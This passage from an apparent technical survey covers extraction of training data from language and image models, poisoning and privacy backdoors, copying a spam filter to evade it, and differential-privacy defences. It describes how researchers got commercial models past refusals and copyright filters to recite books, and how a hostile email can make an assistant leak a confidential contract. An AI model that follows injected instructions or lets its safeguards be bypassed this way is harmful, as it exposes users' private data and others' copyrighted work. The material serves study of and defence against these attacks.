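In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked nine open models whose training data anyone can search. They generated a billion tokens from each model, using five-token prompts from Wikipedia, and searched the output for every stretch of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data. They chose 50 because news articles written after the training data was collected shared no stretch longer than 25 tokens with it, apart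 from direct quotations.

Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output was memorised, and each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings from its training data. These strings overlap (a memorised passage of 100 tokens contains 51 of them), so there are far fewer separate passages. Even so, the old attack worked far better than anyone had been able to show by searching the web by hand.

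ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) at first seemed to have memorised almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues then found an unusual kind of prompt that made it produce ordinary web text instead of chatbot answers, which raised the rate of memorised output 150-fold. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200 in query fees and estimated that further queries would yield over ten times as many.

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the researchers checked the output against nine terabytes of text from public training sets. A match of 50 tokens is strong evidence that the model trained on some copy of the text. Output without a match might still be training data missing from the nine terabytes.

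The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and gave the company 90 days to address it before they published. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. Blocking the prompt would stop this attack but leave the memorised text in the model's parameters. Post-training had apparently not removed the text either, but had made ChatGPT less likely to output it in normal conversation.

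### Photographs from image generators

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) applied the generate-and-rank method to diffusion models, which make pictures from random noise. The attack recovered over a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people and company logos. In one case, a prompt containing only a woman's name returned her photograph from the training data. In tests on smaller models, diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator.

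### Whole books from commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the safeguards on commercial models prevent long extractions. In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to recover thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the US, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was already known to have memorised most of the books.

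The researchers gave each model the start of a book, usually part of its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the answer roughly matched the book's next few words, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini and Grok complied immediately. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request, up to 10,000 per book, until one worked.

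To measure success, they divided the number of matching words by the length of the book. They counted only passages with at least 100 matching words in the right order, allowing for small gaps. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
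| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts recovered 10% or less. The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0%, for example, came to about 3,200 words.

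The safeguards slowed the extraction more often than they stopped it. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off some early runs, but the researchers got around it by changing their settings and requests. They avoided Claude's later refusals by asking for shorter answers. GPT-4.1 was the most resistant and usually refused to go on after the first chapter. It sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier, so it may have memorised more than that chapter.

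As a control, the researchers tried to extract a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. Every model failed at the first step. One book is a small control, but chance could hardly explain a 9,070-word match.

In its attempt to reproduce *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the right characters, setting and mood, but no passage met the 100-word standard. This shows why the researchers required long matches, since a reader who half remembered the novel might have mistaken the scene for the real text.

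When the researchers checked again in December 2025, the method still worked on some of the systems.

### Text that a model almost remembers

Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, try to recover passages that greedy decoding misses because the model prefers a wrong token at one or two points. Their method, membership decoding, compares the target with a small reference model that has probably memorised less. At each step, it considers the target's 20 most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest score:

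score = 2p / (1.5q + 0.5)

Here p is the token's probability in the target model and q its probability in the reference model. Suppose a training message reads "meet me at the quarry". The target model gives "office" a probability of 0.45 and "quarry" 0.40, so greedy decoding picks "office". The reference model gives them 0.50 and 0.10. The scores are then 0.72 for "office" and 1.23 for "quarry", so the attack correctly picks "quarry".

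Chen and Shokri gave Pythia models the start of training texts and tried to recover the last ten tokens. When greedy decoding got one token wrong, membership decoding recovered 5% to 9% of the endings exactly, depending on the model. When greedy decoding got two wrong, it recovered less than 1%. Membership decoding also got 12% to 16% of the endings wrong that greedy decoding got right. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, these figures imply that membership decoding recovers about 10% of all endings, no better than the 10.5% from greedy decoding, so an attacker would gain only by running both.

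The paper also classes 89.5% of the endings as "partially memorised", but that includes every ending with at least one wrong token. A model can predict many tokens of ordinary English without having been trained on the text, so the figure is a poor measure of how much it has memorised.

Diffusion language models learn to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a passage, using the text on both sides of the gap. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, considered an attacker who has a redacted copy of the mail the model was trained on, perhaps because a court ordered its release. The attacker asks the model to fill in the blanks.

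They fine-tuned two diffusion models on 10,000 Enron messages, with five passes over the data, and then blanked out the email addresses and telephone numbers:

| Model | Addresses recovered before fine-tuning | After | Telephone numbers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 1.4% | 40.5% | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| Dream-7B | 2.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 35.8% |

The telephone numbers are stronger evidence of memorisation than the email addresses. Many Enron addresses combine a person's first and last names with the company's domain, so a model that learned this pattern could work out an address from the name in the message. Testing the fine-tuned models on redacted messages outside their training data would show how much of the 40.5% came from such guesses.

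Diffusion models do not necessarily leak more training data than left-to-right models. Using only the text before each address, an attacker recovered 35.9% of the addresses from Llama 2, a left-to-right model fine-tuned on the same mail. The attacker recovered 49.9% by generating 16 candidates for each address and picking the one that best fitted the text on both sides.

Further training on unrelated instructions reduced LLaDA's recall of email addresses but had little effect on its recall of telephone numbers. A mail provider that trains a model on full messages and later releases redacted versions can therefore expose the redacted information.

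Attackers can also combine results from several prompts and models. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) found that small changes to a prompt, smaller models and earlier checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) each revealed different text. Combining the results doubled the amount extracted, even from models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. If a provider keeps an older version available to some customers, testing only the new one will understate what an attacker can extract.

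### Testing whether a leak is genuine

Suppose a customer of the mail provider asks the assistant to draft a reply to a builder. The draft ends with "Send the invoice to Helen Marsh, 14 Mill Lane, 01632 960418." The customer has never heard of Helen Marsh and reports a leak. The line could have come from the assistant's current context, from its training data or from a public source, or the assistant could have made it up.

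The provider should first check whether the details came from the context, because this is the easiest explanation to rule out. It needs the complete input, including the system prompt, the builder's message, any quoted correspondence, attachments and search results. If Helen Marsh's details appear in an old message at the bottom of the thread, the assistant copied them from there. That may still be a privacy breach, since the builder may have no right to see them, but it is not evidence of memorisation. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-2, which could output any string when prompted to repeat it.

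If the context doesn't contain the name, address and number, the provider should search its training mail for all three together. Finding them in another customer's message would be strong evidence of a leak, because the assistant is very unlikely to have guessed an unfamiliar telephone number. Finding only the name would be weak evidence. The provider can also give the same request to the model as it was before fine-tuning on customers' mail. If that model produces the same line, the fine-tuning cannot be the only source.

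A web search might show that Helen Marsh publishes these details on her company's contact page. The assistant could then have learned them from that page during pretraining, from customers' mail, or from both. Small errors can help identify the source. If one customer's message misspells the street as "Mil Lane", the web page spells it correctly, and the draft repeats the misspelling, the message is the more likely source.

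The assistant may also have invented the record. Helen Marsh and Mill Lane might both be real but unconnected. GPT-2 made a similar error when it wrote about a real murder from 2013 and named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. The provider can generate the draft again many times to see whether the telephone number changes. If it does, the number is more likely to be invented, because a memorised number tends to recur. A number that stays the same could still be invented, because a model can repeat a mistake. If the number does not appear in the context, the training mail or any public source, invention is the best explanation. The provider should still correct the draft, because someone may live at 14 Mill Lane.

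Failing to reproduce the line does not settle whether it came from the training mail, as the 273 GPT-2 texts showed. The provider therefore needs to keep the original input and output long enough to investigate a complaint. An outsider who sees the draft but has no access to the training mail can check whether the details are real and public, but not whether another customer's message contained them.

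### How much harm does extracted text do?

Most extractions are arguably minor. The researchers who extracted text from GPT-2 called their attacks "not particularly severe" because the training data was public, and anyone could have found most of the text with a search engine. The books that Ahmed and colleagues recovered are also easy to find, and models probably memorised them because so many copies were online.

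A model can cause harm by revealing information that was already public. GPT-2 reproduced the contact details of someone who had posted them for a software project, and a chatbot might reveal them in an entirely different setting. Carlini and colleagues call this a breach of contextual integrity, meaning that information has left the setting in which its owner shared it. GPT-2 also reproduced pages that their owners had since taken down.

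Wide copying of a text can increase the copyright risk, because models are most likely to reproduce popular books. According to Ahmed and colleagues, two US courts found that training can be fair use but noted that the plaintiffs had not shown the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. A German court, in a ruling then under appeal, found that both the text memorised in a model and the text it outputs can be infringing copies.

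A count of extracted texts also doesn't show how harmful each one is. Of the 604 GPT-2 texts, 16 contained private individuals' contact details, which probably mattered more to the people concerned than all 54 licences and legal notices. A single diagnosis from a clinic's mail could do more damage than a thousand news reports. Models can also leak memorised text without an attack. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorised training text among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3.

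The published counts can't settle the dispute because researchers confirmed leaks by matching model output to public text. They checked ChatGPT's output against a nine-terabyte collection drawn only from public datasets, and GPT-2's output through web searches. Neither method could have confirmed a leak of private text. The evidence therefore contains many leaks of public text partly because outsiders can prove them.

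The mail provider can argue that extracted text was already public only if its model learned that text from the web. Most of the mail used for fine-tuning has never been public, and only the provider can search all of it. The provider should compare samples of the assistant's drafts with that mail and have someone judge each match by what it reveals and about whom.

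## Attacks that combine poisoning, evasion and extraction

A canary test on training mail that nobody has tampered with shows what an outsider could learn without poisoning it. An evasion test on a frozen filter shows how many disguised messages get through if the attacker learns about the filter only from the test messages he sends. An attacker who first poisons the mail or copies the filter can learn more, or get more messages through, than these tests indicate.

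### Mislabelled copies that expose a record

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who adds a few examples to a training set can make the model reveal more about other people's examples. The attacker adds data once and afterwards can only query the finished model.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a clinic's letter was in the training mail of a spam filter. He needs training on the original letter to change the filter's output as much as possible. Planting correctly labelled copies would not help, because the filter would then classify the letter as legitimate with high confidence whether or not it had trained on the original.

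The clearest case is a filter that gives each message the majority label of its five most similar training messages. The attacker plants four copies of the letter, two labelled legitimate and two labelled spam, and a fifth, slightly altered copy labelled spam. If the original isn't in the training mail, these five are the nearest messages and the filter labels the letter spam by three votes to two. If the original is there, it displaces the altered copy and the vote is three to two for legitimate. The filter's verdict on the letter therefore shows with certainty whether the original is in the training mail, provided no other training message is as close to the letter as the altered copy.

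A neural network has no exact tie to break, so Tramèr and colleagues planted several copies of the target, all with the same wrong label. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the usual loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to that label's raw score is p − 1. At p = 0.9999, training on the original barely changes the model. If the copies lower p to 0.02, the original's gradient is almost 10,000 times as large. For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence in the correct label was above 99.9% whether or not the training data included the original. With 16 mislabelled copies added, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% with the original and at most 2.4% without it.

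The researchers tried this on 250 small photographs, using the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) for membership inference. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 7% of members with no planted copies, about 12% with one copy per target and 59% with eight. Eight copies made up about 0.03% of each training set. If one in 100 suspected letters was in the training mail, a positive result at similar rates would be correct 41% of the time without poisoning and 86% with eight copies.

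Poisoning helped most with photographs that had seemed safe. Among the 5% hardest to detect as training members, four poisoned copies raised the share of members found from 0.1% to 43%. The attacker also no longer needed to train shadow models. With 16 poisoned copies, a single loss threshold for all targets found 43% of members at the same false positive rate.

The attacker must know roughly what the target looks like and give every poisoned copy the same wrong label. Using four copies with four different wrong labels worked worse than using no poison. To poison the mail provider's training data, the attacker could send the letter to his own accounts and report it as spam. A cap on near-identical training messages would limit how many copies count.

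Because a language model's training text has no labels to falsify, Tramèr and colleagues planted the words that come before a secret, followed by a string of zeros, to make the model confident in a wrong continuation. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text containing a random six-digit number. Without poisoning, an attacker who used shadow models to help rank all million possible numbers needed a median of 9,018 guesses. With 64 planted passages and control over the text before the secret, the median fell to 230. An attacker could plausibly have such control in email, by writing the message to which the victim replies with the secret.

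As with any canary test, the ranking requires the model's token probabilities. Poisoning helped only when the attacker knew at least the eight tokens immediately before the secret. Still, Tramèr and colleagues warn that audits using ordinary canaries may underestimate what a poisoning attacker can learn.

### Downloaded models that record fine-tuning data

By tampering with a model before the provider downloads it, an attacker can increase leakage without adding anything to the training mail. Two papers from April 2024 share the title *Privacy Backdoors*. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, turned individual units of a network into "data traps" that store a training example in the weights. A trap computes

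h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the numerical form of an input. The attacker sets w and b so that very few inputs make h positive. When one does, the training step changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Someone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can recover the input by division:

x = Δw / Δb

For example, if x is (0.2, 0.9) and ηg is 5, the two weights change by −1.0 and −4.5, and b changes by −5. Dividing each weight change by the change in b gives 0.2 and 0.9, the original x.

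Thousands of later training steps could overwrite this record. Feng and Tramèr therefore amplified the trap's output so much that the first input to activate it usually gets a badly wrong answer. Training corrects the error by lowering w and b so much that the trap never activates again. This fails if the amplified output favours the right answer, which happens with a probability of about one in C when there are C classes.

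The traps recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from image and text classifiers, including nearly perfect copies of some questions used to fine-tune BERT, a language model. But they reduced accuracy, and the published results come from runs in which fine-tuning did not break down. The experiments covered only classifiers whose owner retrains every parameter, so they don't show that the method would work on a writing assistant.

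An attacker without the fine-tuned weights could learn less. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr could tell with certainty whether one example chosen in advance was in the training data, but they reconstructed whole inputs only from simple models.

*Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on language models in which the attacker needs only to query the model after the victim downloads it. The attacker first trains the model to memorise a list of target records, then publishes the model. Fine-tuning reinforces the model's memorisation of the targets that are in the victim's data, while its memorisation of the others fades. The resulting difference in loss makes it easier to infer which targets were in the victim's data.

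They tested this on GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, inserting records of personal information ten times each into the fine-tuning text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of members found was:

| Fine-tuning method | Clean model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added parameters) | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| LoRA on a model rounded to 8 bits | 1.8% | 6.5% |
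| LoRA on a model rounded to 4 bits | 1.6% | 4.9% |

When the researchers fine-tuned all parameters, the clean and tampered models both had a loss of 3.19 on ordinary text, so a quality test would not have told them apart. A trigger scanner would probably miss the tampering too, because the model has no trigger and produces no harmful output. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, which would expose an altered copy that someone else uploaded.

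### Copying a filter in order to evade it

Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial mail filter, wrote its scores into message headers. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) provides code for copying the filter's scoring system. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an attacker could collect the scores, train a copycat model on them and use that model to learn how to write messages that scored better.

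An attacker learns far more from a spam filter's numeric score than from the folder it puts a message in. If the filter adds up word weights, two messages that differ only by word i have scores that differ by wᵢ, so an attacker who sees scores can measure a word's weight with one extra message. One who sees only folders has to work with messages close to the threshold. With enough scored messages, an attacker can estimate many weights at once and then test disguised spam on his own computer.

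According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the case study from the public attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, the researchers searched their copy for influential words. "Asset" and "tyson" improved a message's score, while "software" and "unsub" worsened it. Messages written with this knowledge then scored better on the real system.

PromptRiskDB concludes that the researchers bypassed the filter, but it gives no success rate. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) points out that the engine, MLX, commonly works alongside another scoring service, so a better MLX score doesn't guarantee that an email will be delivered. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists the severity as low (3.7 out of 10).

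Proofpoint responded with mitigations for customers to implement. In general, a provider can strip score headers before messages reach anyone outside its own staff, including in bounces and forwarded mail. It should then retrain the filter, because copies of it built from the old scores would otherwise stay accurate.

### A hostile message that discloses other mail

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in 2025, let a hostile message make the assistant disclose information it could read. Smith and Ingram mention a Copilot vulnerability of this kind, in which documents retrieved to guide the model could cause it to send data out.

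At the mail provider, such an indirect prompt injection first has to evade the spam filter and any check for hostile instructions. Later, when the customer asks for a summary of the week's correspondence, the assistant retrieves the stranger's message along with a confidential contract. The assistant may then put part of the contract into a reply or a web address that the stranger can see.

The contract leaks from the assistant's context, so removing it from the training mail would not prevent the leak, and a test with training canaries would not detect the risk. The provider has to put a unique string in a test mailbox that it keeps out of training, send that mailbox a hostile message, and check everything that leaves the system for the string. It should run the test with the mail filters on and off to see whether the filters or the assistant stops the attack.

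### Which combinations researchers have studied

The systematisation *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, June 2026) calls such combinations collusion because different people may carry out the two attacks. For example, a spammer who has finished probing a filter could sell his test messages and their verdicts to someone who wants to copy the filter. One person can also carry out both attacks.

Their survey found 28 papers in which poisoning affects a later attack on the trained model and 12 in which one attack on a trained model helps another. From these they derived the rule of thumb that two attacks can combine if the first increases something the second depends on, as in the Proofpoint case.

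In the table, attribute inference means working out an unknown detail of a known record, and distribution inference means working out a property of the whole training set, such as the share of mail that came from clinics. Reconstruction includes extraction.

| First attack | Second attacks already studied with it | Combinations with no earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Evasion, membership inference, attribute inference, distribution inference, reconstruction, unequal treatment of groups | Model theft (tested) |
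| Evasion | Model theft, membership inference, distribution inference | Attribute inference, reconstruction |
| Model theft | Evasion, membership inference, attribute inference | Distribution inference (tested), reconstruction |
| Membership inference | Model theft, attribute inference, reconstruction | Evasion, distribution inference |
| Attribute inference | None | Evasion, model theft, membership inference, distribution inference, reconstruction |
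| Distribution inference | Membership inference, attribute inference | Evasion, model theft, reconstruction |
| Reconstruction | Model theft | Evasion; membership, attribute and distribution inference (all three tested) |

Earlier studies covered 12 of the 30 combinations that begin after training. Duddu and colleagues tested four of the other 18, so 14 remain untested proposals.

The strongest new result came from stealing a model and then using the copy for distribution inference. The attacker had to tell which of two slightly different sex ratios, such as 45% or 55%, a training set of faces had. The attacker was right 70% of the time using independently trained models and 99% of the time using copies of the target. The evidence that reconstruction helps membership inference is weaker. On one dataset, the share of training records identified at a low false positive rate rose from 1.5% to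 3.5% when reconstructed records replaced half of the attacker's own data, but only to 2.1% when they replaced three-quarters.

Duddu and colleagues also predicted that poisoning would make a model harder to steal. The copies became less accurate, falling from 85.9% to 78.9% in one test, but the target's accuracy also fell, from 87.4% to 78.2%. The copy was still about as accurate as its target, so the result is only weak evidence that poisoning obstructs theft. The poison rates for this experiment are 0.05% to 0.2% in the paper's text but 5% to 20% in its table. The large drop in accuracy fits the higher figures better.

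The table's categories include attempts to get around a language model's safeguards, but there is no separate category for leakage of information from the model's context. A provider that used only this table would therefore overlook attacks like EchoLeak.

### Chaining the tests

The mail provider can chain its existing tests on an isolated copy of the pipeline.

1. **Match outputs to needs.** For each attack in the threat table, write down what it gives the attacker and what other attacks require. Scores help with copying a filter, and a copy helps with evasion.
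2. **Measure the second attack alone.** Fix its query budget and record its success rate.
3. **Carry out the first attack.** If it changes the training data or the base model, retrain. Otherwise, give the second tester only what a real attacker would have obtained.
4. **Repeat the second attack** with the same budget and several random seeds. Report both success rates and the cost of both stages.
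5. **Block the first attack and run the chain again.** This shows how much of the added risk the fix removes.

Separate tests of the writing assistant can give results that look acceptable and still miss a combined attack. Suppose a canary test ranks a planted six-digit booking number about 9,000th out of a million, an exposure of 6.8, and a poisoning test finds that 64 junk messages do not affect the quality of drafts. If the junk messages instead repeat the words that come before the number, and the tester also chooses those words, the number might rise to about 230th, as in the *Truth Serum* experiment, which would raise its exposure to 12.1.

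Suppose 3% of disguised spam gets past the spam filter when the tester may send only 20 test messages. The tester then collects the filter's spam scores from the headers of forwarded mail, uses them to train a copy of the filter, and tries 50,000 disguises on the copy without contacting the provider. If 40% of the best disguises reach the inbox on their first real attempt, the 20-message limit gives little protection. Repeating the attack without the headers would show whether a copy trained only on which folder each message landed in works nearly as well.

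## Training and serving models so that they leak less

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a trained model, and the limit holds whatever the attacker tries. Because it also makes models less capable, many developers instead rely on measures that reduce capability less but give no such guarantee.

### Two parameters, ε and δ

Take two sets of training mail, D and D′, that differ only in that one of them contains an extra message. Training involves random choices, so either set could produce many different models. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call a training method M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

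Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1, the extra message can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and with ε = 2, at most about 7.4 times. δ allows for a small chance that this limit fails. It should be smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a method that published one randomly chosen customer's message would satisfy the definition with δ equal to that value.

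The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the model's parameters and controls all the other training messages, so the planted copies in *Truth Serum* cannot defeat it. It also covers anything an attacker later computes from the model, including any number of its answers, a property *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) calls immunity to post-processing.

### Private training, step by step

A developer could train normally and add noise to the finished parameters. But nobody has a tight estimate of how much those parameters depend on one example, and Abadi and colleagues note that enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Their method limits each example's influence during training:

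1. **Sample a batch.** Include each training message with the same small probability.
2. **Compute each message's gradient separately.** Ordinary training needs only the average for the batch.
3. **Clip each gradient.** If a gradient g is longer than a chosen limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. **Add noise.** Sum the clipped gradients, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to each parameter's total, divide by the expected batch size and adjust the model.
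5. **Track the privacy spent.** Add the step's privacy cost to a running account, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

With C = 1, σ = 4 and batches of 10,000, one message can move any parameter's average gradient by at most 0.0001, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0004. If thousands of messages move it in the same direction, their combined effect is far larger than the noise. The model can therefore learn how people usually close a letter, but hardly anything from a single letter. Private training uses very large batches because they reduce the noise in the average.

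Adding up the privacy loss from each training step more accurately gives a much smaller ε for the same training. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, training takes 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best earlier method of adding up the steps gave ε = 9.34, and theirs gives ε = 1.26.

The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) warns that results depend heavily on settings such as C, σ and the batch size, and that private training can amplify existing biases. If few of the provider's customers write in Welsh, the noise may hide the patterns their mail shares, so the provider should check drafts in each language separately.

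### The limit on membership inference

Suppose an attacker has a test that looks at the assistant and decides whether a certain letter was in the training mail. Let S be the set of all models for which the test answers yes. If D contains the letter, the true positive rate is Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. If D′ is the same mail without it, the false positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these into the definition gives the bound in *That which we call private* (2019):

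true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 2 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate is at most 7.39 × 0.1%, or about 0.74%, ignoring δ. Without private training, the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4% of members at that false positive rate.

*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that the attacker's certainty is also limited. When δ is zero, an attack can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. With ε = 2, an attacker who starts with a 50% estimate of membership can reach at most 88%, and one who starts at 1% can reach at most 6.9%.

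The bound weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so at a false positive rate of 0.1% the formula places no limit on the true positive rate. Known attacks often succeed less than the worst case allows, and *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points to research that estimates their success at different values of ε. A provider that chose ε = 8 would be relying more on such estimates than on the proof.

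### One message, one customer or one fact

The definition protects whatever D and D′ differ by. If they differ by one message, a customer who wrote many messages has weaker protection. For k messages, ε becomes kε and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 2 per message, a customer with two messages has ε = 4, which raises the limit from 0.74% to 5.5%, and a customer with four messages has ε = 8. Tighter formulas exist for private training, but even with them the guarantee is too weak for someone with hundreds of messages.

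In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) counted the training records from each sender in the Enron mail. The median sender had two, the average was 13.2 and the busiest had 5,049. They then fine-tuned a small GPT-2 so that the privacy guarantee, ε, applied to each sender's mail as a whole. The better of their two methods samples senders instead of messages at each step, averages each sender's gradients and clips that average.

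This protection made the model much worse at predicting unseen mail. Perplexity rose from 18.6 without noise to 28.3 at ε = 8 and 33.4 at ε = 1. A method that capped the number of messages per sender and added enough noise to protect all of them together did almost as well, and is easier to add to existing software.

Even a privacy guarantee for each sender doesn't fully protect what people write in email. When a customer writes to ten people and they quote her in their replies, her words also appear in mail from ten other senders. The guarantee also gives no useful protection to a fact that many senders mention, such as a colleague's illness.

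### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it had pretrained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. Sampling could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records.

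The model is much weaker than an ordinary one of its size:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-e (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

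Privacy accounts for only part of the gap, because VaultGemma uses the older training recipe of Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) also compared VaultGemma with a Gemma 2 model that had the same mix of training data but twice as many parameters. Each model wrote encyclopedia articles from their titles, and software checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% of Gemma 2's. VaultGemma made false statements about what it had failed to learn instead of leaving it out.

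Google also ran the usual 50-token completion test on about a million training samples. It found no exact matches and none within 10% of the original, whereas every non-private Gemma model had reproduced some training text.

### Personal data from a private model

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi looked for memorisation of repeated text, where the privacy guarantee is weakest. They asked VaultGemma to complete 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. It reproduced 7.6% exactly, or 9.8% with five attempts per passage. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters reproduced 10.9%, or 13.6% with five attempts. Some of the difference may come from Gemma 2's larger size.

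Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts that asked for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers contained details of real people. In one, VaultGemma gave the full name and correct employer of someone at a London council, along with an email address and a telephone number. The researchers confirmed that the email address existed, but they confirmed only the country code of the telephone number.

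The researchers couldn't show that these details came from the training data, because Google has not released it. The model might have combined a common name with a familiar employer and constructed the address from the usual pattern. The 1% rate is also unreliable. Six templates and ten names give only 60 different prompts, and the researchers used greedy decoding, so repeating a prompt added no new information.

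The completed passages are better evidence, although the researchers had to assume that VaultGemma's training data overlaps with the Pile. One completion was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character string that a model has practically no chance of guessing. VaultGemma was almost certainly trained on that string, probably many times.

This is consistent with the guarantee. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it will essentially not know a fact that occurs in one training sequence but can generally supply one that occurs in many. For five copies of a sequence, ε adds up to 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, so the bound is nearly useless. Google's memorisation test sampled text evenly from its sources, so it contained little of the heavily repeated text that a model is most likely to memorise. The test's result of zero is fair for typical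 training text, but it doesn't apply to a telephone number that appears on fifty web pages.

### Cheaper measures

**Deduplication** removes repeated text from the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a sequence that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. Their models were much harder to attack after deduplication. But one copy of each sequence still goes into training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that the method isn't enough for bank passwords or medical records, which should not be in training data at all.

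**Masking** replaces names, numbers and addresses with placeholders before training. The model cannot learn a telephone number from a message where it has been masked, but a detector that doesn't recognise the number's format will probably miss every copy of it. The surrounding text can also identify someone, as in "the only vet in the village". Google also filtered some personal information out of VaultGemma's training data, so if the council employee's details came from that data, the filter missed them.

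The provider can test masking by attacking the model before and after fine-tuning and subtracting the first success rate from the second, as *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) does with medical and legal data. In testing whether an attacker could recover people's cities, that study excluded New York and Los Angeles because the model guessed those two for nearly every prompt before fine-tuning.

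**Output filters** block answers that match known training text or look like personal data. The information stays in the model, and a reworded or translated answer may get through. Ahmed and colleagues got past such a filter in Gemini. Filters are still useful against accidental leaks, such as when a customer's ordinary request produces someone else's account number.

**Query limits** also leave the information in the model. They only delay an attacker, who can open more accounts, and they give no protection once someone has copied the parameters.

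**Unlearning** means trying to remove a record from a model after training. The reliable way is to retrain without it. This is easy for a word-scoring spam filter, because the provider can subtract the message's words from its counts. For a language model, developers usually try further training that makes the unwanted text less probable. This may only hide the text, much as post-training hid ChatGPT's memorised passages until researchers found the right prompt. Anyone who kept the older version can also compare the two versions for text whose probability fell sharply, which could reveal what the provider removed.

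### A limit on poisoning that fades quickly

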